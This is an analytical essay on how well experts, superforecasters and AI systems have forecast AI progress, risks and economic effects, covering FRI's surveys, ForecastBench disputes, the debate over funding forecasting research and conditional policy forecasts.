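In its next two surveys, FRI asked many questions twice, once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the forecasts about risks, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports those about benefits. As in the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

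| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The forecasts for 2100 in the rapid and slow worlds are close to the 12% and 2% that the XPT's experts and superforecasters gave. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests some of the old disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. If so, the state of AI in 2030 would be a better early-warning indicator than most of the cruxes FRI tested in 2023.

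A policymaker can also use the table to compare risks with benefits. Going from slow to rapid progress adds four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2050, or more than 30 million expected deaths. At the 2050 rate, rapid progress would take nearly thirty years to save that many lives from the three diseases. The comparison leaves out every other benefit, including ten more years of life for Americans. It also compares two imagined worlds, and doesn't show what would happen if a government tried to slow AI down.

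The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050.

The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic had already released the models, FRI ruled that the order did not count. The ruling follows the written criteria, but someone who wanted to know whether governments were ready to step in could mostly tell from the order.

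### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

The most striking failures were in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In the first LEAP surveys, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

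In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that LEAP's superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the year ended. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

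Events that a good forecaster puts at 5% should happen one time in twenty, so one such miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Two misses in a row, at 5% and 10%, would happen one time in 200 if they were unrelated. That figure overstates the evidence here, because these misses were related and people remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. But the superforecasters made the second forecast after seeing the first one fail, and they still adjusted too little.

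They may have been slow to see progress in their own field too. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting, by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many superforecasters thought beating that score would prove little about real forecasting skill. Alexander reports that AI had matched top humans on ordinary forecasting questions by November.

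Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises their combined forecast as about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most of them already expected AI to advance quickly. They may understand AI better than LEAP's typical expert, or their expectation of fast progress may have happened to suit 2025.

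### Rosenberg's reading of the record

In 2026, Rosenberg wrote that he was "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters in predicting AI capabilities as measured by benchmarks. He thought most forecasters were substantially underestimating progress, with exceptions such as uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task. He found the evidence less clear on AI's adoption, effects on society and risks, and expected LEAP to provide more of it soon.

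Rosenberg is right to keep these subjects apart. The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks but overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory, and governments usually care more about the help to novices. A policymaker who responded to the benchmark errors by raising every forecast about AI would have been even more wrong about the laboratory experiment.

He thinks documenting the underestimation was useful, but that knowing which experts to trust would help much more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was using LEAP to find "Top AI forecasters" and hoped to share results soon, but had not yet named any. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had announced the same plan with an earlier survey. The climate results suggest that if FRI picks the people who best forecast AI benchmarks, it may mostly pick people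 who expect everything to move fast. Their forecasts about jobs or epidemics could be worse than average.

Another problem, which surprised Rosenberg, is that few of the panel's experts in industry and policy expected the kind of transformation that AI company leaders and safety researchers commonly discuss. This made it harder to run what he called a "true horse-race" between the two views. He plans to collect more forecasts from people who expect such a transformation, partly so that FRI can learn what they foresee next if they prove more accurate.

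## 2026: the dispute over whether forecasting helps decision-makers

In spring 2026, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* urged the effective altruism movement to stop funding forecasting research, much of which the movement pays for. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. The criticism is more credible because someone with that record would gain status if forecasting mattered.

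The author compared forecasting to blockchain, arguing that enthusiasts start with a tool they like and look for uses for it, when they should start with a problem and then choose a tool. The author estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, with tens of millions going to FRI. Spending on other causes had gotten hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and prevented about 200,000 malaria deaths. The author knew of no forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision on anything comparable, and suspected that forecasting survives because it is fun and part of the movement's culture.

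This evidence is mostly an absence of success stories, and better decisions are hard to count. But after $100 million, it is fair to ask for a few examples. It is less fair to group FRI with betting sites, as the post does, because FRI runs panels and studies rather than a market.

Rosenberg replied in April that he shared many of the concerns and that the impact of forecasting research was "far from the dream I've long had for it". He promised a fuller account from FRI later. His defence relies largely on what paid panels can do that markets can't.

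### Panels and markets

Few of the experts whom governments consult use forecasting sites in their spare time, and an official report can't easily cite the people who do. FRI pays those experts to answer its forecasting questions. Rosenberg concedes that this preference for credentials may be unfortunate. His argument concerns what officials will read, and it doesn't show that the experts' forecasts are more accurate.

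Markets also price distant, unlikely events badly. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100, and it trades at 2 cents. A trader who is sure the contract is worthless would have to put up 98 cents and wait more than seventy years to earn 2 cents, a total return of about 2%. No sensible trader would do this, so the price could stay at 2 cents even if the true risk were a thousandth of that. Traders also have a reason to keep their best arguments to themselves, whereas FRI can pay people to write theirs down.

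In Rosenberg's experience, decision-makers find conditional policy forecasts most helpful. An example is a forecast of how much a set of safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Markets don't work well for conditional forecasts either. Alexander points out that an organiser has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met, so traders may earn nothing for their work.

Rosenberg gives the dispute over whether economists are right about AI's economic effects as an example of a disagreement worth putting on record. Some researchers at Epoch AI think the profession is badly wrong, while the economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is roughly right. Governments will probably spend many billions of dollars responding to these effects, and economists will have a large say in how. Rosenberg considers it common sense to write down what each side expects before governments spend the money.

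### What the economists expect

FRI has done this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper on which Rosenberg is the fourteenth of fifteen authors. The survey, which took about eight hours, covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the US economy for 2030 and 2050, first based on their own expectations about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The economists gave rapid progress, defined much as in LEAP's surveys, a 14% chance.

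| Median forecast of annual US growth | Five years to 2030 | The same, rapid AI progress | Five years to 2050 | The same, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

If progress is rapid, the economists also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth.

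The forecasts in the table are a problem for Rosenberg's plan to find out whom to trust. The four groups' main forecasts for 2030 are practically identical, so they would prove about equally accurate whether growth was 2.5% or 6%. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists and AI experts differ by only 0.4 percentage points, a gap that an ordinary recession could easily hide. The AI experts' forecasts differ greatly from the other groups' only for 2050, which is too late to help with decisions made now.

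Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within the groups than between them. Scoring individuals would make more sense, as would comparing everyone who expects explosive growth with everyone who doesn't, whatever their profession. The comparison requires enough people who expect explosive growth, and Rosenberg admits that FRI's panels have had too few.

They also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they differ on when such AI will arrive. Someone who correctly forecasts the next five years of AI progress could still be wrong about jobs. An early attempt to rank people by how well they forecast AI progress was also inconclusive. In the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organiser of a yearly AI forecasting survey noted that people with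 timelines before and after 2030 had scored about the same.

The sample is also weak. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3%, finished the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, calls the participants "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates, and 63% had never published in one of the field's top five journals. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which changed the results little. Reweighting can't correct for whatever else distinguishes experts who are willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI.

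The policy questions were closer to what a finance ministry would want to know. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect a retraining programme to add about 2.8 million Americans to the labour force by 2030. They expect a universal basic income to reduce labour force participation by two percentage points. About 72% of the economists supported retraining, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law.

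### Who has used the forecasts

Some of the influence Rosenberg claims is easy to check. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the economic study's main numbers, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a press article on economists and AI that cited the study. Rosenberg also lists the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND among those citing FRI. Citations show that people noticed the work, but not that it changed anyone's decisions.

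Rosenberg says that FRI has presented to the Congressional Budget Office, which produces the economic projections Congress uses. Karger and colleagues support this in their acknowledgements, where they thank people who attended a seminar there. The office projects that about 62% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, while FRI's economists expect 58% even without assuming rapid AI progress. If the office lowered its projection and cited the study, that would be much better evidence of influence than a seminar.

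The best public evidence that forecasting influences decisions concerns a grant programme. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better AI benchmarks, and Rosenberg says the XPT partly inspired it. Participants in the tournament expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks turned out not to be a crux in the dispute about AI's effects. The funder's public write-up cites the XPT, and FRI was told that the tournament played a role, so it is plausible that the forecasts influenced the decision. But Open Philanthropy also funds FRI, including the economic study, so its use of FRI's research is a weaker test of whether forecasting helps decision-makers than a government's use would be.

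Rosenberg's larger claims concern confidential work, so outsiders can't tell what advice FRI gave or whether anyone followed it. He says FRI has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs before it builds or releases more capable models. He also says FRI has advised senior US national security officials, some of whom took an interest when ForecastBench results suggested AI would soon match the best human forecasters.

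One critic in the discussion argued that the companies would have behaved the same way without FRI. Another thought FRI might have made the policies worse, because superforecasters put the risk of extinction so low. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree. That answers the charge that FRI introduced an unusually relaxed view, but superforecasters and experts could both be wrong.

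The original critic warned Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will overrate it, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the evidence. The critic also wanted FRI to estimate what each changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it. For example, raising the chance of a $1 billion improvement by one percentage point would count as $10 million. The request is sensible, but the calculation would usually depend on a small percentage, which the critic also said people are bad at estimating.

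Rosenberg agreed that saying forecasts informed a policy isn't enough to show their value. FRI lets its funders judge that value from confidential case studies, and he hopes to publish more case studies. The funders who have seen them know more about the work than anyone arguing in public, but they also chose to pay for it, so their approval can't settle whether it was worth funding.

Eva Vivalt, who is involved in a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, defended the field but said most organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them. *Powerful Predictions*, a blogger's survey of AI forecasting and policy, also suggests that forecasts get little use. Its author found three government documents that explicitly cited Epoch AI's research, including a British paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but did not have time to search thoroughly.

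Rosenberg thinks one of the big unsolved problems is how to fit conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs. One commenter suggested that leaders commit in advance to how a forecast will change a decision. For example, a ministry might agree to fund retraining if a panel's forecast of job losses passes a certain level. Funders could then check for themselves whether the forecast had affected the decision.

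### Numbers without reasons

Rosenberg also thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed written research. He points to Luca Righetti, an FRI adviser and co-author of its biological-risk study, whose own analysis of how AI might help people make biological weapons sets out the arguments behind such estimates. Rosenberg would ideally like several such reports on every major topic, from experts who disagree with each other, but most of them don't exist.

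A co-founder of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, had made a harsher version of this complaint in 2024. The co-founder argued that tournaments need dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters, so nobody has ten hours to spend on any one question, and the published result is a good number with many comments of uneven quality. The co-founder credited FRI's 2023 collaboration with listing and measuring cruxes, but couldn't use them to improve a model of the world. A search of the collaboration's 150-page report found only two references to the best-known quantitative models of AI progress and risk, both to a podcast appearance.

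Forecasts are harder to use without the reasons behind them, because an official who sees only the numbers can't tell whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose three advisers each say there is a 70% chance that a rival country is building a secret data centre, and each would have said 50% without any evidence. If they used three independent sources, the combined odds are (70/30)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance. If they all used the same satellite image, the chance is still 70%.

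FRI does collect reasons, and the economic study offered $500 prizes for the best ones. According to the study's summary, economists who expected little change pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips. These reasons help a reader understand the forecast, but they don't let anyone change an assumption, such as how fast companies adopt AI, and see the effect on growth.

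### Forecasts from AI

Rosenberg hopes that AI will soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. A policy researcher could then ask exactly the question that matters, upload confidential documents and get an explanation with each forecast. AI systems could also produce the huge numbers of conditional forecasts needed to find good cruxes, work that bores people.

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) main test of how close AI systems are to matching superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate,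 chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

FRI converts Brier scores, B, to an index:

Index = (1 − √B) × 100

Someone who always answers 50% gets an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports scores of 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters in August on questions from prediction platforms.

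Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. FRI compares human forecasts from July 2024 with those of new AI systems answering later questions. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update more.

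The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already said that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The benchmark also favours the humans because, as a reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* observed, it compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

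Good Judgment's other objection was that models could copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters, including the superforecasters, the market price for each question from a prediction platform, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that repeating the price would score 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. FRI told Dominus that it scores the main competitors against the market price on the day forecasts are due, because those competitors have tools to look things up. Repeating that more recent price would score about 72.3, so Cassi's result is hard to explain by copying alone.

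Copying the market price matters for Rosenberg's plan because most of the questions a ministry would ask have no market. FRI's own simple models scored 68.1 when given the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time.

Metaculus ran a better test in the spring, with new questions and professional forecasts that the AI systems couldn't access. The professionals beat a team of the best bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points a year earlier. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. By November, Alexander could also cite the Metaculus Cup as a contest where AI had caught up. Rosenberg's prediction has largely come true for ordinary questions that resolve within months.

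### Testing what a policy would do

A government wants to know what will happen if it acts, and there is much less evidence that AI can forecast this. Alexander, who spoke to FRI's researchers in November, writes that FRI had tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The researchers thought AI had improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

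A conditional forecast gets a score only if its condition comes true. If a panel forecasts the effects of six policies and Congress adopts one, the other five forecasts never get a score. Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts are misleading because of the problem from the 2023 collaboration, that a new law may be a sign of danger. In this invented example, an AI safety law halves the risk of a serious accident whether or not a warning incident has happened first.

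| | Chance | Chance the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning incident | 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| No incident | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The correct conditional forecast is a 3.7% risk if the law passes and 2.4% if it doesn't. The law looks harmful because it mostly passes in the dangerous world. The causal forecast, which assumes Congress passes or rejects the law regardless of any incident, is a 1.8% risk with the law and 3.6% without it.

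A forecaster can estimate the law's effect by asking about each row of the table separately. Ten such background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of experts but manageable for an AI system. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters, and the mistake can't be checked against history because nobody sees the same year both with and without the law.

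FRI's answer is to use *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times to measure that decision's true effect. This would show whether an AI system can tell a causal question from a conditional one, though a system that can do so in *Freeciv* may not be able to do so for questions about Congress.

Randomised experiments can test forecasts of a policy's effects in the real world, because random assignment breaks the link between the policy and the circumstances that led to it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) describes AI models that predicted results from researchers' published study plans. Across 3,068 effects from 39 papers, the forecasts were clearly more accurate than guessing either no effect or the average effect in other papers, and the models'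 stated ranges contained the true effect about as often as they should. This is good evidence that AI can forecast things like whether a retraining scheme will raise participants' earnings. It is weaker evidence that AI can forecast the effects of a national licensing law for AI, which no government can assign at random.
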